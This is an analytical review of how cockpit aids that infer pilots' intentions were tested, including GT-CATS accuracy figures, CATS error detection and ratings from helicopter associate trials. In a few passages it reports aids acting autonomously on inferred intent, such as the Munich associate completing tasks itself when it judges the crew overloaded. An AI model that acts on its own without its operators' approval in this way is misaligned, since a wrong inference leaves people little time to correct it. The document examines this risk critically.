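| Contradicts the graph | Weak evidence against the graph | Strong support for it |

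If the aid infers that a pilot is preparing to land and he confirms this when asked, his answer is treated only as a lack of evidence of a problem. He may agree because the inference is right, or because it sounds reasonable and he sees no need to object. He has less reason to say no unless something is wrong.

Suppose a pilot accepts 95% of correct suggestions but also 60% of suggestions that are wrong but plausible. When he accepts a suggestion, the odds that it is correct rise by a factor of only about 1.6, but when he rejects one, they fall by a factor of eight. Suppose the evaluator then deliberately offers him a flight-management display that, according to the graph, he doesn't need. If he rejects it, the odds that the graph is right about the display rise by a factor of eight.

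A pilot's rejection of a wrong suggestion is evidence for the graph only if the suggestion was plausible enough that he might have accepted it. A pilot would reject a checklist for parking the aircraft during a missile attack whether or not the graph was correct. Rouse and Hammer found that plausible wrong suggestions were hard to invent during the mission, and thought evaluators would need software to help. Their experiment was therefore much better at finding faults in the graph than at showing which parts were right.

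The evaluators' rule that the pilot is always correct was also hard to follow. When the pilot objected to the map zooming out to 200 nautical miles, they attributed his objection to a lack of training, reasoning that pilots with more experience of the aid would understand why it did so. They conceded that the display could still mislead a pilot whose sensors covered only half that distance. An evaluator who can attribute objections to a lack of training risks explaining away real faults, especially after helping to build the system, as these evaluators had.

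Rouse and Hammer acknowledge that one pilot and one mission aren't enough for firm conclusions. The pilot's familiarity with the aid may have helped him notice subtle problems, but it could also have led him to accept displays that would confuse someone new to it. He was also watching a recorded mission flown by someone else, who wasn't an expert pilot and had chosen some displays just to show what the system could do. Several displays the retired pilot criticised turned out to be that person's choices, not the aid's.

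This is a serious limitation for testing intent inference. The retired pilot could say what he would have wanted on the screen during such a mission, but he couldn't know what the person flying had been trying to do. In some cases that person had been trying to give a demonstration, an intention there was no reason to include in the plan-goal graph. Rouse and Hammer suggest adding pilots and missions as long as new types of problem keep appearing. More pilots watching the same replay would probably find more faults in the displays, but they couldn't test whether the aid inferred their intentions correctly, because none of them would be flying.

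## How well CATS read pilots in a simulator and in flight

Callantine and colleagues evaluated GT-CATS (later just CATS) by having airline pilots manage the autopilot of a simulated Boeing 757/767. The software tracked the pilots as they flew, so the researchers could check each inference against what the same pilot did next. It predicted a pilot's next activities from the state of the aircraft and air traffic control instructions, then tried to explain each action using those predictions. When an action matched none of them, a revision process searched for another acceptable way to do what the situation required.

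### Ten pilots and fifty flights

Ten pilots from a major airline volunteered. All were qualified on the 757/767 and had one to five years' experience with it, although one hadn't flown it for 500 days. In a session of about four and a half hours, each pilot flew an orientation flight and then five test flights. Two of the test flights went from Atlanta to Birmingham, two from Charlotte to Atlanta, and one from Los Angeles to San Francisco. They ran from take-off to the clearance for the final approach, but the simulator skipped most of the cruise.

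The simulator consisted of three computer monitors and a mouse. Each pilot flew alone and clicked on the switches and knobs. The route was already loaded in the flight management system, a computer that stores the flight plan and can steer the aircraft along it. The pilots never had to reprogram the system. In a questionnaire afterwards, they gave the simulator and the flights positive ratings for realism on average.

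The experimenter acted as air traffic control and gave the pilot another clearance, an instruction to fly a particular altitude, heading or speed, each time the aircraft reached a set point. The researchers chose clearances to make pilots use a wide range of autoflight modes. They also issued extra clearances, 18% of the total, so that later ones would still come at the right moments.

Pilots could usually obey a clearance in more than one way. To climb, they could use vertical navigation (VNAV), which follows the climb stored in the flight management system, or flight level change, which climbs to an altitude the pilot has dialled in. To steer, they could use lateral navigation (LNAV), which follows the stored route, or heading select, which turns the aircraft to a heading set on a dial. GT-CATS predicted VNAV when the stored profile would satisfy a clearance, even where the researchers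 thought pilots would probably choose flight level change, so some of its predictions were likely to fail.

GT-CATS could detect 15 types of action. All of them were switch presses or knob settings that controlled the autopilot or the engines' thrust.

### What counted as a correct explanation

An explanation was correct only if it linked the action to the mode the pilot went on to use or was already using. Suppose air traffic control clears a pilot to a new altitude, and GT-CATS predicts that he will dial it in so he can use VNAV. If he dials it in but then presses the flight level change switch, GT-CATS has predicted the right action but explained it incorrectly.

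This is a stricter test than counting how many actions the software predicted. It is also easy to apply, because the aircraft's data show which mode is engaged. But it assumes the pilot wanted the engaged mode. If a pilot meant to select VNAV but hit flight level change and began an acceptable climb, GT-CATS could explain the slip as a deliberate choice and score a success. The experimenter asked pilots to explain their actions when the reason wasn't obvious, which could expose some such slips, but the score itself depends on the engaged mode.

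The rule also covers only a small part of a pilot's intent. It tests whether GT-CATS identified the mode an action was for, but not whether it identified why the pilot preferred that mode.

### Just under 80%

The pilots performed 2,089 detectable actions, about 42 per flight. GT-CATS explained 1,664 of them correctly, or just under 80%:

| Result | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and explained correctly | 1,069 | 51.2% |
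| Not predicted, but explained correctly after revision | 595 | 28.5% |
| Predicted, but explained wrongly | 38 | 1.8% |
| Not predicted, and explained wrongly after revision | 51 | 2.4% |
| Not predicted, and left unexplained | 329 | 15.7% |
| Missing from the part of the model active at the time | 7 | 0.3% |

GT-CATS seldom gave a wrong explanation. When it failed, it usually gave none. That is safer than a wrong explanation for an aid that chooses displays, since the aid can leave the screen unchanged, but more troublesome for an aid that detects errors, because such an aid looks for unexplained actions.

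CATS's predictions alone would have explained only about half of the pilots' actions. More than a third of its correct explanations came from revision, which happens after the action and is therefore too late for an aid meant to prepare a display in advance.

The pilots fulfilled 1,107 of GT-CATS's predictions and never fulfilled another 317. Callantine and colleagues attribute the unfulfilled ones mostly to changes in the situation or to pilots choosing another mode.

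The results varied a great deal by type of action:

| Action | Times detected | Explained correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the heading knob | 535 | 71% |
| Turn the speed knob | 349 | 92% |
| Turn the altitude knob | 341 | 80% |
| Press heading select | 199 | 97% |
| Press VNAV | 183 | 84% |
| Press flight level change | 170 | 69% |
| Press LNAV | 92 | 84% |
| Select a thrust setting | 50 | 96% |
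| Engage the autopilot | 50 | 94% |
| Override the stored speed | 36 | 100% |
| Press heading hold | 23 | 17% |
| Use one of four rarer controls | 61 | 28% |

Callantine and colleagues write that GT-CATS correctly explained at least 75% of the actions for two thirds of the action types, but by the counts in their appendix it reached that level for only eight of the 15 types. The overall score is higher than the typical score for a type because pilots used the well-modelled controls more often.

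GT-CATS also misread more of the actions of pilots who selected one mode and immediately replaced it with another, either to explore the simulator or because their first choice was unsuitable. OFMspert had similar trouble with operators who were browsing.

### The 94% that nobody tested

The evaluation's best-known figure is higher, at 94%. This is the share of pilots' actions that Callantine and colleagues conclude GT-CATS could interpret with minor adjustments. They arrived at it by examining the model's failures and estimating which ones they could fix. They didn't run the adjusted model on new pilots, and they describe the main changes as unverified.

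The 94% also includes the roughly 2% of actions that the researchers classified as pilot errors. GT-CATS was right not to find a sensible purpose for these, but it didn't explain them. Without them, the projected figure is about 92%:

| | Share of all actions |
|---|---|
| Explained correctly in the test | 80% |
| Explainable after minor adjustments, by the researchers' estimate | 13% |
| Pilot errors | 2% |
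| Still in need of further research | 6% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

The largest adjustment concerns the heading knob. When the aircraft was following its stored route in LNAV, turning this knob did not change its path. Pilots turned it anyway because the knob moves a line on the navigation display, and keeping that line on the route made it easier to see whether LNAV was working properly. The model did not include this use of the knob, and these actions made up about 36% of those that GT-CATS failed to explain correctly. Adding this use improves the model, and the change would probably work for other pilots with the same habit.

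The adjustment for the altitude knob improves intent inference less convincingly. The original model treated setting the altitude as always being preparation for a particular mode, and GT-CATS often picked the wrong mode. The researchers propose making the setting a separate task, since pilots dial in each new altitude whatever mode they intend to use. This describes pilots better, but the score would rise partly because the software would no longer have to infer the mode. An aid using the adjusted model would identify that the pilot was entering the cleared altitude, which it could have predicted from the clearance.

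A smaller change would let GT-CATS look ahead to the next phase of flight. Pilots sometimes started preparing for a phase slightly before the software switched to it. In a few cases they began their descent before the planned point, and GT-CATS interpreted this as a change of cruising altitude.

The poor result for heading hold came from a single pilot, who used heading select to turn to the assigned heading and then pressed heading hold. Callantine and colleagues call this "highly unorthodox", but count it as a fault in the model rather than a pilot error.

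### Why the figure doesn't carry over to air combat

GT-CATS received the same clearances as the pilot, so it didn't have to infer the pilot's goal. If a controller cleared the aircraft to descend to 8,000 feet, the software had to infer only which of a few modes the pilot would use to get there.

According to Callantine and colleagues, the method requires written procedures for meeting the operator's goals, and the goals must be in a form a computer can compare with the state of the system. Together, the goals and the state must determine a single set of functions for the operator to perform. The Army helicopter pilot who suddenly turned hard had no instruction from anyone, and the turn could have served several goals. A score for identifying modes does not estimate how often an aid would choose the correct goal in such a case.

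The actions were also all discrete switch presses and knob settings. A fighter pilot in a turning fight may fly by hand with the autopilot off, which would leave few mode selections for GT-CATS to track. OFMspert could not represent hand flying on the 727 either.

The test involved no enemy, and a cooperative controller gave new goals one at a time, in words. In combat, a missile launch can replace the pilot's goal without any message that the aid can read. The pilot also has a reason to avoid standard patterns, because being predictable gives an opponent an advantage.

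Even in this calm setting, workload affected the predictions. The researchers found that pilots chose lower levels of automation as they became busier, whereas GT-CATS generally predicted higher ones. It had no measure of workload, so its predictions were probably worst when the pilot had the least time to correct an aid.

### When an unexpected action is a mistake

The evaluation measured how often GT-CATS could explain what pilots did. But according to NASA's *Crew Activity Tracking System (CATS)*, the system's later purpose was to detect deviations from correct operations that may affect safety. To do that, the software has to distinguish a mistake from a sensible alternative and from an action its designers forgot to model.

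In the evaluation, GT-CATS failed to predict 982 pilot actions, but most of these weren't mistakes. It found an acceptable purpose for 595 of them. The researchers judged only about 40 actions to be errors of commission, in which the pilot did something wrong rather than leaving something out. Most of the rest came from gaps or ambiguities in the model, which left out the use of the heading knob, for example.

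The most common error involved VNAV. After turning on the autopilot, some pilots pressed the VNAV switch without noticing that the aircraft had already begun to level off at its cleared altitude. Others tried to engage VNAV or flight level change before setting a new altitude. None of the errors threatened safety. In most of these cases, the pilot had a clear and legitimate goal but misjudged the aircraft's mode or the input it required. Even when an aid infers the pilot's intention correctly, it therefore still has to work out whether the action will achieve it.

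GT-CATS couldn't explain 336 actions, including seven that were missing from the active part of the model. If a cockpit aid had warned the pilot about each one, only about one warning in eight would have concerned an error, and pilots would have received roughly six false warnings per flight. The warnings would also have missed some errors, because when a pilot turned the right knob to the wrong value, GT-CATS explained the action. The researchers didn't count these actions as errors.

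The software's handling of omissions would have produced even fewer useful warnings. GT-CATS marked a predicted action as late 126 times because the pilot hadn't performed it in time. The pilots later performed 53 of those actions and never performed the other 73, but the researchers recorded only one genuine omission, by a pilot who failed to engage heading hold before take-off. Some late actions may have deserved a reminder, but nearly all the flags appeared because a pilot was slow or had chosen another method.

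These figures come from software that wasn't yet designed to give warnings, and a better model would give fewer false warnings. But even if all the proposed adjustments worked, GT-CATS would still misread about three actions for every error the pilots made.

### A missed turn in the full-mission simulator

At NASA's Ames Research Center, CATS tracked crews in a full-motion simulator of an advanced airliner. *Online Analysis of High Fidelity Simulation Data* (Callantine, 2000) describes how an analyst in another room watched copies of the crew's instruments alongside the software's predictions. If the aircraft was flying too fast, for example, the analyst could check whether the crew had failed to extend the speed brakes. NASA was using the simulator to study new air traffic procedures, and CATS helped researchers find the interesting parts of the recordings.

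When CATS can't interpret an action, an analyst can use a recording to see what else the crew was doing and decide whether the action was an error or the model was incomplete. Callantine gives no figures for how often CATS was right in this simulator.

*Analysis of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Data Using Model-Based Activity Tracking* (Callantine, 2001) describes a case that shows what CATS could add to a plot of the aircraft's path. A crew is cleared for an arrival route and told to "expect" a particular path from there to the runway. The correct technique is to load this path into the flight management system but leave a gap in the route until the controller confirms it. If no confirmation comes before the aircraft reaches the waypoint GOKKA, the crew must hold its heading and wait for instructions.

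If a crew closes the gap in the route early, LNAV will follow the completed route. CATS marks the early closure as an error because the controller hasn't yet cleared the final path. As the aircraft reaches GOKKA, CATS predicts that the crew will press heading hold. One crew in the simulator didn't, and the aircraft turned towards the runway without clearance. CATS identified the omission after a preset delay.

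An experienced analyst would have noticed the turn on a plot. CATS was useful because it connected the turn to the earlier programming, which might otherwise take a long investigation. It could do this because its data included the exact wording of the clearance, including the word "expect", and everything the crew had typed into the flight management system.

The same case shows how much CATS's definition of an error depends on its model. Closing the gap early doesn't move the aircraft. A pilot might do it deliberately to save work later, intending to press heading hold if the confirmation didn't come. CATS would still mark the action as an error, because its model contains the preferred technique and not the pilot's plan. Callantine accepts that this puts a burden on airlines, whose managers would have to define when each action is appropriate and make sure crews know it.

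### Forty-two seconds in a real 757

CATS later processed data from NASA Langley Research Center's Boeing 757 research aircraft. The aircraft recorded its state, including its autoflight modes and autopilot panel settings, more than five times a second. It had no digital record of clearances, so an observer in the cockpit wrote them down. The data also didn't include what the crew typed into the flight management system.

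Callantine (2002), in *Activity Tracking for Pilot Error Detection from Flight Data*, follows one event from start to finish. The aircraft was level at 12,000 feet when the crew received clearance to climb to 16,000:

| What the crew did | What CATS did |
|---|---|
| Received the clearance | Predicted that they would dial in 16,000 feet |
| Pressed VNAV instead | Found no match and waited for more data |
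| Remained level, because VNAV needs a new altitude before it will engage | Marked the VNAV press as an error |
| Began turning the altitude knob | Matched this to its prediction and ignored the incomplete value |
| Pressed VNAV again before the altitude was set, then finished setting it | Recorded the altitude as correct and later marked the second VNAV press as an error |
| Pressed flight level change twice | Accepted both presses once that mode engaged, although it had predicted VNAV |
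| Began to climb, then pressed VNAV once more | Recorded the VNAV press as correct |

The sequence took about 42 seconds, and the pilots corrected the problem themselves. They never saw an alert, because CATS ran on the recorded data afterwards, at 12 to 22 times real-time speed.

CATS handled several difficult points well. It didn't treat the half-finished altitude setting as a wrong value, and it accepted flight level change as a reasonable way to climb. It also waited to judge the VNAV press until it could check whether the aircraft had responded.

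That response identified the error. The clearance and the VNAV press both indicated that the pilot intended to climb to 16,000 feet, and the press was wrong only because the altitude wasn't ready. This method relies on the aircraft working properly. If a fault had kept VNAV from engaging, the same rule could have led CATS to treat a correct press as a pilot error, much as the Pilot's Associate could mistake a failed sensor for unlocked landing gear.

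Whether this was much of a mistake is also debatable. Two pilots were working at once, and one seems to have pressed the switch before the other had turned the knob. Callantine calls the errors insignificant and says it would be unreasonable to hold a flight-test crew to strict procedures. CATS found errors because he applied a model of preferred airline practice to a crew that wasn't obliged to follow it.

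Callantine also used the model to generate mistakes that simulated pilots might make. In *Detecting and Simulating Pilot Errors for Safety Enhancement* (Callantine, 2003), the program's first list for this situation contained doing nothing, pressing flight level change and pressing LNAV. The VNAV press that the real crew had made appeared only when he let the program draw on a wider part of the model. Even a good account of correct behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to likely mistakes.

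### No published false-alarm rate

The VNAV slip was the only one that CATS detected in data from "several flights", according to Callantine. He doesn't say how many actions those flights included, how many flags were false or how many errors CATS missed. None of these reports on CATS, from 1999 to 2003, includes a false-alarm rate. The flight data therefore show that CATS can detect a real slip, but not how much a crew should trust its warnings.

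Two known sources of false alarms remained. Callantine writes that the time CATS waits before reporting an omission should depend on the situation, since a delay that is harmless in cruise may matter just before a turn. He also says CATS should recognise browsing instead of marking it as a possible error, and describes this as continuing research.

An analyst can easily dismiss a false flag after the flight. False flags are much more of a problem in the cockpit because errors are rare. If each flight contains about 42 detectable actions, as in the 1999 test, software that wrongly flagged 1% of correct actions would give a false warning about once every two and a half flights. A crew that makes one minor slip in several flights could easily see more false warnings than real ones.

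## Trials of complete aids and what crews said

CATS gave no warnings and didn't change the displays, so the pilots it tracked never had to put up with its mistakes. To find out how many mistakes pilots will tolerate, researchers need to have them fly with a complete aid that acts on its inferences. The Pilot's Associate demonstrations might have done this, but for much of the programme the engineers were still trying to make the software fast enough for a pilot to use.

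### Two hours for one minute of flight

In June 1988, McDonnell's ground-attack version of the Pilot's Associate needed about two hours of computing for each minute of simulated flight. Lizza, Banks and Whelan explain in the AGARD proceedings that the team had designed the software for a hypothetical computer with a great many parallel processors. The engineers had to imitate this computer on seven machines, which had to pass their changes to one another before the simulation could advance. Only one of the six planned mission segments ran on fully integrated software.

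The three officers also call the programme's second demonstration a resounding technical and operational success. That is hard to reconcile with these figures, unless they mainly meant Lockheed's version.

Lockheed's air-to-air version, the subject of Banks and Lizza's article, also ran slower than real time, so Rouse and Hammer's retired pilot had to watch a replay. The replay showed the aid keeping up with a pilot, which the live software couldn't yet do.

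McDonnell's team rebuilt its system in five months. Its goal for the next demonstration, scheduled for February 1989, was to run no more than ten times slower than real time. The new version kept up with real time in a full cockpit inside a 40-foot dome. But Lizza, Banks and Whelan warn against overstating this result, because the system was only a skeleton of what the team had planned. For example, the route planner searched a map of dangerous areas that had taken the engineers several minutes to compute beforehand. Most of the interface's functions, including the one for pilot intent, were also skeletal, so the first McDonnell version fast enough for a pilot had little intent inference to test.

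The mission didn't require much inference either. The aircraft crossed into enemy territory at 200 feet and 450 knots to attack a column of tanks. When a missile site's radar came on, the aid planned a route around the site. When a radio data message then assigned a different target, the aid planned a route to it. Later it selected sensors and displays for the attack. Most of these changes followed from events the aircraft could detect, so the aid could have made them without working out what the pilot intended.

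The October 1990 demonstration was more ambitious, with two aircraft, a choice of missions and a danger map that the aid updated in flight. Lizza, Banks and Whelan still thought the software lacked depth. Their account reports speed measurements and lists working functions, but includes no pilot ratings or count of how often the aid inferred the pilot's intent correctly.

Other parts of the programme came closer to a test with pilots. Payne (1988) describes Demonstration One, an early Boeing project that connected prototypes of four expert systems to an engineering flight simulator. *Verification and validation testing of the Pilot's Associate* (Geddes, 1991) sets out Lockheed's plan for testing its aid, from computer simulations of combat to an evaluation of operational performance with people in the cockpit. Only that last evaluation could have shown whether pilots accepted the aid.

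David S., Lockheed's technical lead, writes in *Artificial Intelligence Became Reality* (2013) that Air Force pilots praised the final demonstration. He doesn't say how many pilots there were or what they liked, and he was writing about twenty years later about a project he calls the highlight of his career. His recollection is weak evidence that the aid worked well, though it is slight evidence that not every pilot who saw it disliked it.

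### Who said that crews objected?

Funk and Miller, however, write that engineers had found it difficult to build systems correct enough for users to accept. They also call making an aid too autonomous a critical mistake, and say they had made it "to some extent" on the Pilot's Associate.

Engineers have little reason to invent a failing in their own work, so this admission deserves more weight than the praise. But it is vague, because Funk and Miller don't quote a pilot or describe a trial in which pilots switched the aid off. They blame the aid's silence and autonomy more than its accuracy, and doubt that pilots would trust a silent aid even if it were always right. They were also comparing the Pilot's Associate with a later system they had worked on, which had the feature they were recommending.

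Engineers appear to have expected pilots to resist. At the NATO symposium in 1991, a Dutch participant asked whether the Pilot's Associate would monitor the pilot's performance and warn him when his reasoning went wrong. The reply was that the foundation for this existed, but the area was "very 'pilot-sensitive'". The symposium's official evaluator, Edward Gliatti of Wright Laboratory, concluded that designers would have to introduce such aids gradually to win pilots' confidence.

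Pilots took part in a workshop that the American, British and German air forces held in Bavaria in September 1990. According to Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), the aircrew issues the workshop raised were trust in the electronic crew member and which partner would adapt to the other. The participants expected that the pilot would have to adapt for the time being, since no existing system truly learned.

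A British Tornado pilot came to the workshop sceptical and left thinking that an electronic crew member could save his life by guiding him home after a strike when he was low on fuel. He had heard the idea discussed but had not used such an aid in combat. The aid would also hardly need to infer his intent in that situation, because a pilot who has hit his target and is running out of fuel almost certainly wants to go home.

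A pilot criticised the Pilot's Associate in detail during Rouse and Hammer's replay, but mostly for its displays, not for misreading intent. There is therefore little evidence that pilots rejected the Pilot's Associate because it misread their intent. The Army's helicopter programme provides better evidence.

### Four crews in the Army's simulator

In February and March 1998, eight pilots flew the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate in Boeing's full-mission simulator in Mesa, Arizona. They worked in four crews, and each crew trained and flew together as it would in the field. Miller describes the setting as realistic, with views projected on a dome and people playing the roles of the operations centre, the artillery and up to three wingmen. Before the tests, each pilot trained for about 11 hours in the simulator and 14 in a classroom, spread over two weeks.

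The researchers compared two versions of the same advanced cockpit. Both had new sensors, communications and targeting equipment, but only one had the associate, which combined sensor information, assessed the situation, suggested plans and managed the displays.

Each crew first flew 14 scenarios, half of them with the associate. These lasted 20 to 50 minutes and exercised particular functions. The crew then flew four full missions of 1 to 1.5 hours, two with the associate and two without, in which it received a commander's objectives and chose its own tactics. The full missions were about equally complex, and the researchers varied whether crews flew first with or without the associate so that practice wouldn't favour either condition.

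Intent inference played a small part. The Crew Intent Estimator worked for only one task, "actions on contact", which covers a crew's first response to an unexpected enemy. The associate could change pages and symbols, place pop-up windows, and move or zoom the map, but it couldn't reassign tasks.

The pilots answered questionnaires after their last full mission in each version. They could mark any point on a five-point scale, and gave these average ratings:

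| What the pilots rated | Average | What the scale means |
|---|---|---|
| How often the aid began "actions on contact" when the crew's intent or the mission called for it | 4.15 | 1 = never, 2 = seldom, 3 = now and then, 4 = frequently, 5 = always |
| How often it did so when the pilot meant to continue past the threat | 2.40 | Same scale |
| Usefulness of seeing what the aid took to be the mission's current task | 4.4 | 1 = of no use, 3 = of use, 4 = of considerable use, 5 = extremely useful |
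| Usefulness of seeing what it took to be the pilot's task | 4.3 | Same scale |
| Usefulness of seeing what it took to be the copilot's task | 4.3 | Same scale |
| Usefulness of seeing the aid's own task | 4.0 | Same scale |

The last four rows are about the intent display, a line of small buttons that also let the pilots correct the aid. Pilots liked it, though some complained that they hadn't had enough training with it.

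Before the simulation, the researchers set 3.5 as a satisfactory score for each of the four ways of managing the displays, and three reached it. Pilots said they rarely had to correct the aid's choice of symbols. Their ratings averaged 4.5 on a scale where 4 meant "seldom" and 5 meant "never". Another function averaged 2.63, between "frequently" and "now and then".

Pilots rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire that scores the demands of a task from 0 to 100. The average was 46 with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference. Ratings of time pressure fell from 62 to 46, physical demand from 54 to 40 and effort from 63 to 49. Frustration fell from 53 to 46, although that difference narrowly missed significance. If unwanted display changes had badly annoyed the pilots, frustration should have risen.

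The pilots also rated themselves about half a point more effective with the associate across four types of mission task. But their ratings of their own performance on the workload questionnaire did not differ significantly. Miller suggests that on the questionnaire they may have judged themselves against what they should have achieved with the cockpit they had. The researchers were still analysing the crews' actual performance when he published these results, so the results don't show whether the crews performed better with the associate.

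The sample of eight pilots was small, and the two members of each crew shared their missions, so their ratings weren't fully independent. The comparison also covered the whole associate, so it can't show how much the Crew Intent Estimator contributed.

### What a rating of 2.40 can't tell you

The ratings of 4.15 and 2.40 reflect how often pilots thought something happened. They aren't a hit rate and a false-positive rate, and no formula converts them into percentages. Two pilots may describe the same frequency as "seldom" and "now and then", and a pilot who has just spent an hour fighting may remember the one badly timed display change and forget five harmless ones.

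Even if every pilot remembered perfectly, the ratings wouldn't show what share of the aid's inferences were right, because that also depends on how often the crews had the intention being inferred. Suppose a crew wants to react to 10 threats and fly past another 40. An aid that begins "actions on contact" for 90% of the first group and 20% of the second is right 9 times and wrong 8 times. Pilots could fairly say it "frequently" reacted when it should and "seldom" when it shouldn't, although nearly half of its reactions were wrong.

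The ratings also combine two ways of starting the "actions on contact" task, which would have looked much the same from the cockpit. The Crew Intent Estimator could infer the task from the crew's behaviour, but the associate also started it automatically whenever the sensors detected an unexpected threat. When the task began although the crew meant to fly on, the estimator may have inferred their intent wrongly, or a sensor report may have triggered the task before the aid had estimated intent.

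Miller's list of planned repairs leaves both possibilities open. The team wanted to stop the aid from starting "actions on contact" when the crew was making a deliberate attack, either by blocking the task in that situation or by better distinguishing the crew's intentions. Blocking the task could work even if the estimator's inferences did not become more accurate.

To measure accuracy, the researchers could have logged each time the task started and what triggered it, then replayed those moments to the crew and asked what they had been trying to do. They would also have needed to ask about contacts where the aid did nothing. Pilots may easily overlook those misses, because a display that fails to change looks normal.

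### Why did all eight pilots leave it on?

The pilots could switch off any or all of the display functions before or during a mission. In the full missions, all eight pilots left every function on, although they reported that the aid sometimes misjudged their intentions and that they occasionally had to correct it.

At least some military pilots, in a demanding simulation, found an imperfect aid worth having, which is direct evidence against the belief that crews will reject an aid once it misreads them. The pilots also rated the aid as almost always predictable, and Miller thinks this and the intent display may have made them more tolerant. That is a reasonable guess, but the researchers didn't test the aid without the display or with less predictable behaviour.

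The choice is limited evidence because each crew flew only two full missions with the associate, after two weeks of training on it, and knew that the purpose was to evaluate it. A pilot might leave a function on out of curiosity or courtesy, or because switching it off took attention needed elsewhere. Months of ordinary flying would be a harder test, since crews might tolerate an irritation for two missions but not every day.

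The mistakes were also fairly minor, since a pilot could restore a lost map symbol or switch back from the wrong page. Crews might have been much quicker to turn off a function that sent reports without their approval.

### An associate that usually waits

An associate system at the Bundeswehr University Munich took over tasks from its crew. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes tests with trained military helicopter pilots in the university's mission simulator. One crew member flew the helicopter while the other, the commander, also directed several uncrewed aircraft that scouted the route.

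The associate breaks the mission plan down into elementary tasks. It uses the crew's button presses, control movements, speech and gaze to infer which tasks they are performing. It then estimates how much the current and upcoming tasks will demand of their sight, hearing, thought, hands and speech.

Three kinds of event can lead it to intervene: the crew hasn't done a planned task in time, it predicts that they will soon have too much to do, or something critical happens, such as a system failure. What it does then depends on how much the crew can handle:

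| Situation | What the associate does |
|---|---|
| The crew could deal with the problem but isn't working on it | Displays a message and highlights the relevant objects |
| Dealing with it would overload the crew | Offers a solution at the press of a button, or automates more of the work |
| The crew can't deal with it and the risk is high | Does the task itself and announces this aloud |

In one mission, a heavily loaded helicopter was taking off while enemy troops approached from the south. The pilot had to use more than the engines' maximum continuous power and prepare for a sharp turn. He hadn't completed the after-take-off checklist, which also switches on the helicopter's electronic defences. The associate detected that he was flying the take-off and working out his position at the same time, which both relied heavily on vision. It inferred that he was overloaded and completed the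 checklist for him. On a seven-point scale, he rated this 6 for both feeling supported and timing, but 5 for how clear the associate's strategy was.

In another case, the commander forgot to send an uncrewed aircraft to scout the next part of the route. The associate had the mission planner propose the missing task and, because time was short, accepted the proposal on its own. The commander rated this very helpful.

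Brand and Schulte went through 45 interventions in detail with the crews:

| Pilots' judgement | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| The type of help suited the situation | 93% |
| The intervention was useful | 87% |
| They felt supported | 84% |
| The timing was appropriate | 78% |
| They clearly understood the type of help | 78% |
| The associate took away too much work | 11% |
| The associate did too little | 14% |

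None of these figures measures how often the associate was wrong about what the crew was doing. About six of the 45 interventions weren't rated useful, but the help may have come too late, or the pilot may have been about to do the task anyway. A pilot might also have welcomed a reminder that was based on a mistaken inference. The 45 cases also don't include times when the associate should have stepped in but didn't.

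The high ratings are still encouraging, particularly since some interventions changed more than a display. Brand and Schulte say the associate prevented the total loss of the helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear just before touchdown. They had no comparison flights without the associate, so it isn't certain that the pilots would have crashed. In 67% of the interventions, the pilots said they'd had enough time to solve the problem. Brand and Schulte also don't give the number of pilots, so one dissatisfied person could account for several of the poor ratings.

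The ratings don't resolve another problem with the associate, which treats a planned task as neglected if the crew hasn't done it in time. Brand and Schulte acknowledge that crews sometimes depart from a plan on purpose. A mistake normally does limited harm because the associate starts with a message that the pilot can ignore. But if it assesses the crew as overloaded and the danger as high, it does the task itself, when the pilot has the least time to notice and undo a mistake.

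## Deployed aircraft that act against their crews' intentions

An airliner's autopilot follows the autoflight mode its pilot selects until the pilot selects another or a built-in rule changes it. Its failures can show the consequences of a mismatch between crew and machine, how long the crew may take to notice it, and whether they can still correct it. They can't show how often intent inference goes wrong, because the autopilot doesn't infer what the pilot wants. An aid that inferred the wrong goal would leave its crew in much the same position, except that the pilots might not have pressed anything that could explain its behaviour.

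*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) defines an automation surprise as a situation in which the autoflight system does something the crew didn't expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually notice these surprises from the aircraft's movements rather than from the displays, for instance when the aircraft flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover.

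According to Woods and Sarter, automation is most likely to surprise pilots when three conditions coincide: it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilots don't fully understand how it works, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing or will do next. An associate that acts on inferred goals meets the first condition by design, so its designers have to work harder to help pilots understand it and to give them feedback.

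### What surprised airline pilots

For *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. The 135 who replied had an average of 944 hours on the aircraft. About two thirds agreed that its automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Earlier experience of a highly automated cockpit seemed to help. Of the 19 pilots who had it, 42% were still surprised, compared with 72% of the others.

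In the incidents the pilots described, vertical navigation (VNAV) caused the most trouble. In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the pilots hadn't updated the cruising altitude in the flight management system. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. After the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its stored path. The dive set off an alert at air traffic control, and the aircraft accelerated to its maximum permitted speed.

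Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots hadn't commanded. Most often, a pilot had told the autopilot to climb or descend at a fixed rate that was too high for the aircraft to keep its speed within the target range. The automation then switched to "level change" mode to protect the speed. The rate of climb or descent could change dramatically although nobody had touched a control.

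These reports show what kinds of surprise occur, but not how often per flight. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had experienced a surprise may have been more likely to reply.

Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews during 15 training sessions for the 737-300 and saw similar problems. Pilots soon learned the standard procedures, but even in the last sessions many struggled with complex or unfamiliar situations. For example, the aircraft changed automatically to altitude hold when it levelled off, so pilots had to select a climb mode again before the next climb, but they could lose track of the change.

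For their third study, they had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 for the airline, and six were finishing their training. An instructor played the second pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer asked questions and introduced failures. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine jobs such as changing the route. Unusual situations were much harder:

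| What the pilots had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 16 of 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 5 named both, 12 named one and 3 named neither |
| Say when go-around mode becomes available during a descent | 5 knew the altitude |
| Get out of approach mode once the aircraft was following the landing beams | 3 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |
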